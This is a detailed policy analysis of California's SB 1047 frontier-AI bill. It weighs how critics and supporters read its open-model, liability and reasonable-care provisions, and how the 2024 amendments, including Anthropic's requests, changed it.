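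That dealt with the extreme case but not the usual one. Leaked figures, which committee staff thought roughly right, suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. That is about 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer. The original developer would have had to vouch for every alteration made with an amount of data between those two. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote, in an analysis that otherwise defended the bill firmly.

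Ng had made the same point in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, writing that there was "no known defense" against fine-tuning an open model to remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Alexander, by contrast, supposed that ordinary refusal training would count as a sufficient safeguard. Mowshowitz disagreed in his longer post. He wrote that developers of open models should assume a malicious user will strip out the safeguards first, so a plan relying on refusals needed replacing. Mowshowitz was right, because the safeguards had to be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". A developer could safely publish weights only if the model lacked the dangerous ability to begin with.

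Ng's account of the law was weaker than his account of the technology. The bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of enormous harms. It did not cover ordinary misuse or require developers to guarantee any outcome. Ng, however, compared it to a law making motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, and said no AI builder could ensure against such use.

Chau's example in From the New World has similar problems. He described a model that writes a harmless introductory email, which somebody then sends with a link to malware. He argued that the developer "could still be held liable" because the bill's definition of a derivative included combinations with other software. But pasting a link into the email combines it with the model's output, not with the model. An automated phishing program built around the model would have been a derivative, but even then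 the harm would have had to meet the two tests that Ball's phishing email failed.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted in his longer post, made a better attempt with numbers. The FBI put losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, that model would play some part in more than $500 million of damage each year, even if it made no difference to the total. Two requirements in the bill counted against this argument: the cyberattacks had to be on critical infrastructure, and the model had to make the harm significantly easier to cause. But the list of harms also included other threats "of comparable severity". Mowshowitz thought a sum of small frauds would not qualify but wanted the bill to state this explicitly.

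Another of his critics, Charles Foster, pointed out a problem that no compute limit would solve, in which one company releases a safe model, a second releases a dangerous one, and a third cheaply combines them. Mowshowitz admitted he might not have noticed this, and relied on his other amendment, the comparison with safe models, to protect the first company.

The disputes over drafting reflected a disagreement about who was to blame when someone misused a model. The Foundation held that if a hacker fine-tuned Llama 3 to write malicious code, the fault lay with the hacker, not Meta, just as nobody blamed Microsoft for crimes committed on a PC. Nick Moran, another critic, compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books. Mowshowitz replied that writing the words is most of the cost of a book. He argued that if a very small fine-tune was enough to turn a model into an adviser on chemical weapons,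 whoever released the model had done most of the work. His reply is persuasive in that case but less so for general skills such as programming, which both hackers and network defenders use.

### Open models

Mowshowitz quoted Ball's claim that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models" and answered that no existing open model would count as covered. That was true, but Ball's claim was about new models. Hardly any new open models would have met the compute or performance test either. The one open model that might qualify soon was the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta was still training. Even a covered model could be published if its developer showed that it had no hazardous capability. Ball's claim was therefore wrong about almost every open model planned for release in 2024.

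The defenders conceded that the bill could eventually restrict some open models. The Forum writer wrote that it would in practice prevent the open release of any model with a hazardous capability. Alexander agreed that this would "eventually make open source impossible" at the frontier, and asked, "Sounds . . . good?" Mowshowitz thought the bill might eventually cap open models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better protections went further.

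So both sides expected the bill to eventually stop some open releases, but they disagreed about how soon and whether that would be a loss. Mowshowitz nevertheless wrote in the longer post that the bill did "the opposite" of targeting open source. That was a fair description of the shutdown clause and the advisory committee on open-source AI that the bill would have set up, but not of the duty to prevent harm from derivatives, which weighed most on developers who published their weights.

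### Startups and universities

The guides were right about startups as of 2024. The Foundation itself wrote that training runs of this size cost hundreds of millions of dollars and were unlikely to burden small companies soon. It worried instead that the definition was vague, but it quoted a phrase about models "of otherwise similar general capability" that the legislature had removed from the definition by 16 April, more than a month earlier. Chau also misdescribed the performance test, writing that a model could qualify on "any of" several unspecified benchmarks, when the bill's text referred to the benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance.

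Mowshowitz also made a slip here when he told Asterisk's readers that a model below the compute threshold was not covered if it "doesn't outperform" models above it. A model that only equalled them would have been covered too, as he explained correctly further down. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, thought the clause existed to deny efficient newcomers a cheaper way to comply. Mowshowitz answered that compute was only an approximation for capability, so an equally capable model should have equal duties. This matches the purpose Senate staff had given in April. Still, the clause would have had the effect Chilson disliked, because a small company that found a cheap way to match the leaders would have taken on their obligations.

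Chau's better argument was that falling compute prices would bring more companies under the bill every year, because the May text had no dollar figure. He expected the bill to reach a wide range of models in roughly four years. Mowshowitz wrote that it would not affect small developers "for years", so the two nearly agreed on timing. The $100 million condition, in the text by 5 June, largely resolved Chau's objection.

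Most startups do not train frontier models, so the bill would have affected them, if at all, through models trained by others. The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers of derivative models had "no new duties", and Alexander wrote that they could do "whatever they want". Neither mentioned that, until the June amendments, the bill required the original developer of a model without an exemption to set "reasonable requirements" for those who built on it. This might have added conditions to a startup's licence, even though the startup would have had no duty to the state.

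Universities also faced no direct burden, since research on an existing model triggered no obligations and no academic laboratory was near the threshold. The bill even helped them by letting operators of large computing clusters, who had to publish uniform prices, give academic institutions free or discounted access. Li and Chau worried that universities and startups would have fewer good open models to work with, which depended on what Meta and a few others decided to publish. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term.

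### Where the guides claimed too much

The most serious error concerned legal liability. In his longer post, Mowshowitz wrote that a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions was "a complete defense", even after a catastrophe. The bill protected good faith only when a developer mistakenly claimed an exemption and reported the error in time. He also suggested that following the rules might shield companies from ordinary lawsuits. Compliance might have helped a company show that it had been careful, but the bill stated that its duties did not relieve anyone of obligations under other law.

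His account of the Frontier Model Division was also incomplete. He was right that it could not arrest anyone or block a release, contrary to what Chau's organisation had implied. But he listed tasks such as issuing guidance and publishing incident reports, added "That's all", and told readers that the government did not dictate what went into a developer's plans. The bill required developers without an exemption to implement the Division's guidance, and under the 5 June text their protocols also had to meet any further criteria it set. On perjury, he made a sound legal point but supported it with conviction figures from the federal courts, although the bill would have created a state offence.

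Alexander's summary was less precise. He listed three of the bill's four categories of harm and left out the open-ended one about comparable threats, which let him conclude that the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid". He also thought safety testing would probably add less than 1 percent to the cost of a large model, but didn't say how he got that figure.

The guides also went out of date quickly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. Mowshowitz had promised that a developer behind the state of the art would face minimal requirements, because it could claim the limited duty exemption. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so every covered model carried the full set of duties. The Forum writer, who had expected the exemption to play a large part in keeping the bill narrow, added a note to the post. The writer thought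 the change would probably make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety, and that the bill was probably still worth passing, though the case for it was now less certain.

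## How criticism changed SB 1047, June to August 2024

Wiener was planning changes to SB 1047 before the Senate voted on it. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, he wrote that a "flurry of posts on social media" had raised good-faith concerns along with inaccurate and inflammatory claims. He had since met people from startups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering new definitions of a covered model and a derivative model. In the same letter he defended the perjury penalty and a clause on public pricing, both of which had been dropped from the bill by the end of August.

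Wiener's own amendments were in print on 5 June, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added more at its hearing on 18 June. In a letter dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the company behind the Claude models, told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. After the committee voted on 15 August, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the new amendments. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so the reasons it gives are the supporters' own account.

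| In print | Old text | New text | Who had asked | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Covered model: more than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations, and a computing cost above $100 million | Startups, academics, online critics | Strong for the group: Wiener announced it after meeting them. None for any one writer |
| 5 June | Any modified copy is a derivative, however much extra training it has had | Not a derivative after fine-tuning with over 25% of the original compute | Mowshowitz, open-source developers | Moderate: Mowshowitz had proposed the same figure |
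| 20 June | Limited duty exemption for models that lack hazardous capabilities | No exemption | Nobody had asked for full duties on every model, but the California Chamber of Commerce had attacked the exemption | Strong: committee staff quoted the Chamber |
| 19 August | Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board | No Division; an existing agency takes over, with a nine-member Board | Ball, Cowen, Anthropic | Strong for Anthropic, indirect for the others |
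| 19 August | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance, no new crime | Startups, investors, Anthropic | Moderate: Wiener had resisted the critics until Anthropic wrote |
| 19 August | Fine-tuner takes over responsibility at 3 × 10^25 operations | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Anthropic, open-source developers | Strong: the figure is in Anthropic's letter |
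| 19 August | Large penalties possible without harm | Only after harm or where there is an imminent risk, with some exceptions | Anthropic | Strong: this was its main request |
| 19 August | Uniform public prices for models and computing power | No such rule | Startups, larger companies, Anthropic | Strong: Calvin cited their feedback |

### Why Mowshowitz called the June text weaker

The 5 June text removed the performance test as an alternative to the threshold of 10^26 operations. It added a second condition, that the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Wiener had announced the cost condition shortly before at a town hall, where he said "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer.

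Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed most of the 5 June changes but wrote that replacing "or" with "and" made his heart sink. The change meant that the law would reach fewer models each year instead of more. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, $100 million already bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar figure set the effective threshold. If prices halved, the threshold would rise to 2.9 × 10^26. Models below that level would also become more capable as training methods improved.

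Mowshowitz was right about this, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised the same problem two weeks later. They wrote that if a 10^26 model came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature might have to pass another law to change the figure. But the immediate effect was small, since staff thought the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the required compute. Mowshowitz hoped the change would hardly matter, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

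He blamed industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" for pressuring Wiener into the change. Some of the claims were false, but Chau was right that the May text would have covered more companies every year as prices fell. Wiener had also told the AI community in May that the bill covered only models "today costing over $100 million". That was true then, but without the amendment it would have stopped being true.

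Two of the other changes were close to what Mowshowitz had asked for: the 25 percent rule for fine-tuning, and a test for hazardous capability that used exempt models as the baseline. He called the first "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a post by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, quoted his explanation of the 25 percent rule.

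Neither change lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 June the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure, which is only 3 percent of the compute for a model trained on 10^27 operations. It also dropped the comparison with other models, because staff worried that the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people if its maker could have stabbed them just as easily with a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with a narrower exception for harms caused by information that was already public. The bill did not return to the broader question of whether the model had made a harm easier to cause until the August text, which required that the developer had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

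### The end of the limited duty exemption

The Assembly committee had two reasons for abolishing the limited duty exemption. The bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so staff thought it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Staff also objected that developers had to judge a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22".

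A developer without the exemption could still train its model, so the Chamber was repeating the mistake that Senate staff had corrected in April. Other trade groups had made the same mistake in a coalition letter of 8 May to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024). They objected that the bill would "require" a positive safety determination before training, although the legislature had made the determination optional and renamed it three weeks earlier.

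The clearest link between a criticism and an amendment in June involves a criticism that misread the bill. The Chamber's members had complained that the exemption was too hard to get, but the amendment made it unavailable to everyone, the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a supporter's guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, had predicted that only about three organisations would need the full precautions at any one time, because the others could argue that they were training a weaker model and claim the exemption straight away. Once the exemption was removed, a company that spent $100 million on a model well behind the leaders had to write a protocol before training, assess the risks before release and certify its compliance every year. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, a date the August text brought forward to 2026.

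The writer was probably right that the requirements would not have made most such models safer. But ordinary benchmarks do not directly test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so for some models a developer's own tests might have found something the benchmarks missed. The exemption had been the bill's main way of sparing companies behind the frontier. Without it, the bill could spare them only through the $100 million condition, which Mowshowitz disliked.

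Much of the committee's work made the bill stricter in ways no critic had asked for. The 5 June text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Staff looked the word up in a dictionary and worried that it might only mean trying not to, so they added an outright prohibition.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic already had a written policy for dealing with catastrophic risks and thought every frontier developer should have one, but it objected to the state deciding what those policies contained. It had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product launch, and it feared that a new agency would write rules that turned out to be wrong. It proposed that developers write and publish their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would be able to act only if a developer had no plan,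 ignored its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen and a weakness in the plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability.

Anthropic wanted the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the compute threshold. The Division did disappear. According to Calvin, its three most important tasks moved to the agency, which would adjust the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The committee had created the Board of Frontier Models in June to supervise the Division. Anthropic had not asked for a Board, but it remained and grew from five members to nine. Besides the open-source and industry members, it would now include specialists in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological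 and nuclear weapons.

The agency would also write binding regulations for auditors, while the Division could only have issued guidance to them.

The limit on penalties was the most important concession. The June text let the Attorney General seek a share of a model's development cost as a penalty, even if the violation had done no harm. The August text allowed such fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and it based them on the cost of computing power alone. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster. But his summary overstated the limit by telling readers that fines required a critical harm. The clause he quoted further down covered any death or injury that a violation caused, and smaller penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers did not depend on harm.

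Under the August text, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred. The June bill had allowed such orders only in cases of harm or imminent risk. The August text dropped that condition and left the orders to general California law, under which, Calvin wrote, a court must find a threat of irreparable injury. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, therefore overstated the change in reporting that Anthropic had removed the threat of legal action by the Attorney General.

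The amended bill also dropped the penalty of perjury. Anthropic had called criminal penalties "not essential" to the bill's aims. Companies would submit statements of compliance to the Attorney General, and existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still apply to those statements.

Anthropic also wanted a company that fine-tuned another developer's model to become responsible for the result only after spending $10 million, or 10 percent of the original cost if that was more. The legislature adopted the $10 million minimum but left out the percentage. Clark estimated that 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning, cost about $21 million, so the minimum would have made no difference at 2024 prices. But the June text would have let the Division lower the compute threshold from 2027, with no minimum cost to protect small companies. Anyone who warned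 about this in July was reading the bill correctly. Under the August text, no agency could make a company that spent less than $10 million responsible for a fine-tuned model.

Calvin presented the $10 million floor as protection for open source. It protected people who adapt open models, but left the original developer responsible for every version that cost less than that to make. As computing became cheaper, the floor could only increase the responsibility of a company such as Meta.

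Anthropic thought the uniform pricing rule had nothing to do with catastrophes and might distort the market. Mowshowitz called the rule's removal a strict improvement.

The legislature turned down several other requests. Operators of computing clusters still had to identify their customers. Developers still had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic had wanted, and the open-ended category of comparable harms stayed in the bill. In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but was not certain.

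### Whose criticism counted

Wiener said openly that Anthropic had influenced the August text. In the statement Crouse reproduces, he wrote that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything the company wanted. This statement and the matching details are much better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the order of events. But not everything in the August text began with Anthropic. In June, Assembly staff had already recorded Wiener's promises to rework the enforcement provisions, develop the Board's structure and move CalCompute, the public computing cluster, into the university system.

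Open-source developers and startups had their clearest success in June, when Wiener announced the new definitions after meeting them. He had promised to "placate those open-source concerns", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. They gained less in August. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the new amendments "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. His judgment is too harsh on the $10 million floor, and the phrase "materially enabled" was a useful safeguard for anyone who published a model. But the amendments only partly answered open-source developers' main objection, that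 a developer could not foresee every small fine-tune.

Among the newsletter writers, Mowshowitz has the best claim to having influenced a specific clause, the 25 percent rule. Ball has a weaker claim to having influenced the removal of the Division. He had criticized it since February, but in June the committee expanded its powers, letting it accredit auditors and adjust the compute thresholds. It was removed only after Anthropic objected. Mowshowitz credited Cowen, Ball and Anthropic together, writing, "They all got their wish."

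Ball may still have helped change the bill indirectly. Anthropic argued that much of the opposition came from provisions the bill did not need, and reported that "many stakeholders reasonably worry" about the Division's wide discretion. Ball and Cowen had spread that worry for months. Inaccurate talk of jail probably had a similar effect on the perjury clause. Wiener had kept the penalty, explaining correctly, twice, that honest mistakes were not a crime. But the talk had made the clause a political liability, and Anthropic gave him a respectable reason to drop it.

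One of Ball's better criticisms, made in February, was of the duty to "implement all covered guidance". The June committee text met this objection by requiring developers only to "consider" guidance. Staff did not single out the change when they explained their amendments, and only the timing connects it to Ball. That is weak evidence that he influenced it.

### Ball's case that the core flaws remained

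Ball had called Anthropic's July letter thoughtful and had hoped for a compromise. But in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional, he concluded that the bill kept most of its important flaws and was still "California's effort to strangle AI".

Ball argued that the Division "still exists in all but name" and that the Board's safety guidelines would become de facto rules shaped by political pressure. Mowshowitz replied that "shall consider" is a weak standard and that nobody had to follow the guidance. That is correct as a description of the text, but Ball was concerned with what happens in practice, and Anthropic shared some of his concern. The agency's guidance on safety plans would be non-binding, but the agency would also set the conditions for audits, and auditors had to check whether a company had taken "reasonable care". A company that ignored the guidance would therefore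 have had to explain why to its auditor. Anthropic thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm, but the ambiguous wording worried it. Still, some of the Division's powers were dropped. The tasks that moved to the agency do not include the annual review of every developer's certificate or the power to charge fees, which Ball had criticised in February.

The bill required developers to publish their safety plans, with redactions where necessary, and to show the Attorney General the full version on request. Ball pointed out that testing whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons can involve classified information. A developer that had done such tests with the federal government might have to give California material that federal law forbade it to share.

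The bill let developers redact information that was confidential under federal law, but only from the published copy, so redaction did not solve this problem. Ball did not mention a clause that addressed it better by suspending a developer's duties where they conflicted with a contract with a federal agency. Mowshowitz thought that this was already the law and that the clause only made it explicit. The clause would have protected a company doing classified tests under contract. It is less clear whether an informal testing arrangement counted as a contract, but federal secrecy law would override a conflicting state duty anyway. Ball had found a real gap in the drafting, though developers were unlikely to face the choice he described.

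He was less careful with the definition of critical harm. He wrote that it "includes 'providing precise instructions' for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure", and that users could trick nearly any current model into giving such instructions. The clause applied only if such an attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. He had left out the same condition when he described the phishing email to Cowen's readers in April.

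Ball also thought Wiener's amendments left out an important part of Anthropic's proposal. As he read Anthropic's letter, a company's safety plan would have largely determined whether it was liable, while the bill made the plan only one of several things a court could consider. He feared this would amount to strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it has been. He acknowledged that others read the letter differently, and its detailed list supports them. Anthropic asked there for the quality of the plan to be "a factor" in judging reasonable care, and the amended bill made it one. The bill also still required a failure of reasonable care, so it did not impose strict liability.

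Ball took the weapons specialists on the Board as proof that the subject belonged to the federal government. Anthropic agreed that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle national security, but it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Democrats in California's congressional delegation were also dissatisfied. In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the effort to add flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

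Ball admitted that part of his reaction came from having to face any compromise on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed. If AI were already so dangerous that releasing a model without mandatory tests was reckless, he wrote, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" to reduce the risk. He did not think AI was that dangerous yet, and he wanted evidence before the state acted. Mowshowitz thought that waiting for evidence could mean waiting for the catastrophe, but he put disbelief in catastrophic harm first among the good reasons to oppose the bill.

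## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Ball's fear of strict liability was about how a court would judge a developer whose model had helped cause a disaster. Successive versions of SB 1047 set three standards for this, each using the word "reasonable". In February the word described the developer's grounds for thinking its model lacked a dangerous ability. By June it described the confidence that the developer's safety plan had to give, and in August it described the developer's conduct.

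### Three standards in seven months

The February version of the bill would have exempted a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A developer that could not would have needed reasonable safeguards before release. The quoted phrase was still in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysed it in April.

By 5 June the exemption depended on whether the developer could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and moved the phrase into the rules for safety and security protocols. The protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". It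 also had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

The June change made the standard easier to meet, which critics of the word "assurance" rarely acknowledged. A model can have a dangerous ability and still pose an acceptable risk, for instance if its developer keeps it on its own servers and monitors how people use it. Such a model failed the test under the exemption but could pass under the revised protocol rules.

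The California Legislature's final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." It required a protocol whose protections, if carried out, would meet the developer's duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, the developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm.

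A developer can take reasonable care without providing reasonable assurance, because care depends on what the developer did and assurance depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a company runs every test that experts recommend and finds no problems, but the tests are too crude to support a confident conclusion. It has probably taken reasonable care, but its protocol may not provide reasonable assurance. Mowshowitz was therefore right to call the August wording "a more relaxed standard".

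### Did assurance mean a guarantee?

Critics often treated the earlier standards as a demand for certainty. Ball told Marginal Revolution's readers in April that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". Mowshowitz answered that reasonable assurance had never meant "prove nothing will ever happen", though people kept reading it that way.

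Ordinary usage supports him. Company auditors give investors reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Their professional standards describe this as a high level of assurance, but not certainty, since auditors check samples and fraud can be hidden from them. An auditor who does the work properly and misses a well-concealed fraud has still met the standard. Federal nuclear rules likewise require the regulator to find reasonable assurance, before a reactor can operate, that it will not endanger the public. Regulators have licensed many reactors without believing that an accident was impossible.

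The June text was harder to apply than the auditing standard, because auditors have accounting rules, sampling methods and decades of court decisions to help them judge how much evidence is enough. AI developers in 2024 had no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that the bill required safety standards "that simply do not exist". That is a better objection than the one about guarantees, because a developer could understand that assurance meant less than certainty and still not know how to provide it.

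The legislature's staff did not settle the matter. In April, Senate staff noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but worried that the bill relied on it in so many places that it would be hard to interpret. They wanted concrete benchmarks for both prosecutors and developers. Assembly staff defended the bill more firmly but, like the critics, described it as requiring a guarantee when they discussed fine-tuning. They wrote that the original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had altered below the compute threshold, and doubted that this was possible. The text they were describing required only reasonable assurance and reasonable safeguards. If the bill's own analysts could make this mistake, critics who made it were not necessarily acting in bad faith.

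### What the law already required

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it already applied to AI developers when SB 1047 was drafted. The Senate analysis cited as existing law the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. An injured person who sues must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the loss as a result. A judge or jury compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done in the same position.

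The standard takes account of cost. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality, in which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a test costs $3 million and would lower the chance of a $600 million disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $6 million, so a careful developer runs the test. If it cost $10 million and achieved no more, the developer could reasonably skip it. Juries seldom do such sums, but the formula explains why larger possible disasters call for more precautions.

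Ball wrote that preventing others from turning an open model to harmful uses might make it perform worse, and objected that "the bill is silent on these issues". The bill did not need to mention them, because a court weighs lost performance as part of the burden.

Mowshowitz explained the standard at length but made two slips. He wrote that companies "get to determine what is reasonable", although he had said a few paragraphs earlier that judges and juries decide. Companies choose their precautions, but a court may later find them inadequate. He also copied a dictionary definition that calls reasonable care a subjective test. The test is objective, so a company that sincerely believed it had done enough is still negligent if a careful developer would have done more.

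### Would the result have been strict liability?

Ball opened his August post by imagining a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Such a law would have imposed strict liability, because taking care would have been no defence, and nothing in SB 1047 resembled it. He later argued, more carefully, that the bill might have the same effect in practice, because a good safety plan would not protect a developer in court.

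The final text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on every one and still lose in court. After a disaster, lawyers can usually name a test that might have caught the problem, and jurors who know the outcome may think the danger was more obvious than it was.

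The bill would also have given such lawyers evidence. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement assessing the risk that following their protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harms. Ball predicted that developers of open models would in effect be confessing that their models were less secure than closed ones. A plaintiff could have quoted the statement to show that the developer had foreseen the danger. But a frank assessment would also have helped a developer under the fourth consideration, and concealing the risk would have left it in a worse position than disclosing it.

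Such uncertainty is normal in negligence law. Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In 1932, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, though the trade had no general custom of carrying them. Mowshowitz mentioned the opposite worry to Ball's, that the normal practice of AI companies might itself be reckless. If a plan as good as everyone else's had been a complete defence, the few companies at the frontier could have set their own legal standard. The words "not conclusive" would have let a court reject that standard. Ball could reasonably prefer a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who follows certain steps, but the lack of one did not make the liability strict.

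Ball missed a clause that would have supported his argument better. The final text kept the outright prohibition that the Assembly committee had added in June, under which a developer "shall not" release a covered model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. This clause did not mention reasonable care, and the four considerations applied only to the duties that did. Read literally, it would have made it illegal for a company to release an unreasonably dangerous model even if the company had tested the model carefully and found nothing.

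A court might have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known at the time, and the two standards would then have converged, but the text did not require this. Even on the harsher reading, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and a disaster alone would not have proved this. Mowshowitz also overlooked the clause's independent effect when he wrote that a company whose plan nominally covered the requirements could violate the statute only by failing to take reasonable care or by not following its own procedures.

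### What the bill added to negligence law

Mowshowitz's main answer to Ball was that developers already faced these lawsuits. He wrote that a company whose careless release of a model caused a catastrophe would be sued under existing law and would probably "lose big". He thought the bill mainly added transparency by making companies publish their plans and test results, which would help victims prove negligence and careful companies disprove it. The bill also gave the Attorney General clear standing to sue.

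He also reported an argument from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, that tort law exists to deter negligence as well as to compensate victims. Writing down what care requires can therefore be useful even if the underlying duty stays the same, because a developer is more likely to take precautions set out in a statute than ones a judge might identify ten years later.

Mowshowitz was right about the duty but too confident about the lawsuits. When a stranger commits a crime with a company's product, a court first has to decide whether the company owed the victim any duty to prevent it. Courts also often deny compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the cost of an attack on a power grid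 would be lost business of this kind. The Attorney General's penalties would not have depended on those rules.

The bill would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to someone else in exchange for using the product. Ball considered broad liability waivers one of the foundations of open-source software, while Mowshowitz summarised the provision in a single line. The provision would have had limited effect, because an electricity company attacked by hackers using a model would never have agreed to the model's licence, so a waiver would not bind it. But it would have stopped developers from requiring users to reimburse them for liability under the act.

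Mowshowitz asked how the bill could threaten anyone's business if the conduct it prohibited was already unlawful. He answered that the new rules would make negligence "much harder to get away with". That is a good reason to support the bill, but it also means developers' expected legal costs would have risen, as Ball warned.

### Materially enabled harm and public information

In the June text, a critical harm was one that a model had "caused or enabled". The August text changed this to "caused or materially enabled" without defining "materially enabled". Mowshowitz took it to mean a substantial contribution that made a difference to the outcome. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. In that case the developer of the safe model has not materially enabled the harm.

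Mowshowitz went further than the wording allows when he wrote that "there cannot have been alternative means". Suppose a gang used a model to carry out an attack in a week for $5,000, when hiring skilled hackers would have taken six months and cost $5 million. A court could easily find that the model had materially enabled the attack, even though the gang had an alternative.

A separate exclusion covered harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources. This was narrower than the June version, which had excluded anything "otherwise publicly accessible", so the amendment increased developers' exposure. Calvin explained that expertly synthesizing obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon should count as a critical harm, even though anyone could in theory read the papers.

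The new test was hard to apply. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that few technical instructions would qualify for the exclusion, because the ordinary person of tort law knows that ice makes roads slippery but might not know much that programmers consider basic. The post added that failing to qualify would not by itself make the developer liable, because a court would still have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. For example, a criminal who could easily have hired a human expert might not have needed the model.

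Ball did not mention the exclusion when he warned that users could trick nearly any current model into giving precise instructions for a cyberattack. If an ordinary person could have found the same instructions online, the resulting harm would not have counted, however much damage it caused. But the public source could not be a covered model, so a developer could not have defended itself by pointing out that a competitor's covered model gave the same answer.

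### A $600 million cyberattack

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, enough to exceed the 10^26 threshold, and releases it in 2026. A criminal group then uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a regional electricity network, causing $600 million in damage. The group could not have done this without the model. Other developers had been testing their models for this ability, but the company had skipped the test.

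Whether the bill covered the company would probably not depend on where it had its headquarters. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) read the bill as covering any developer that offered its services in California.

| | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
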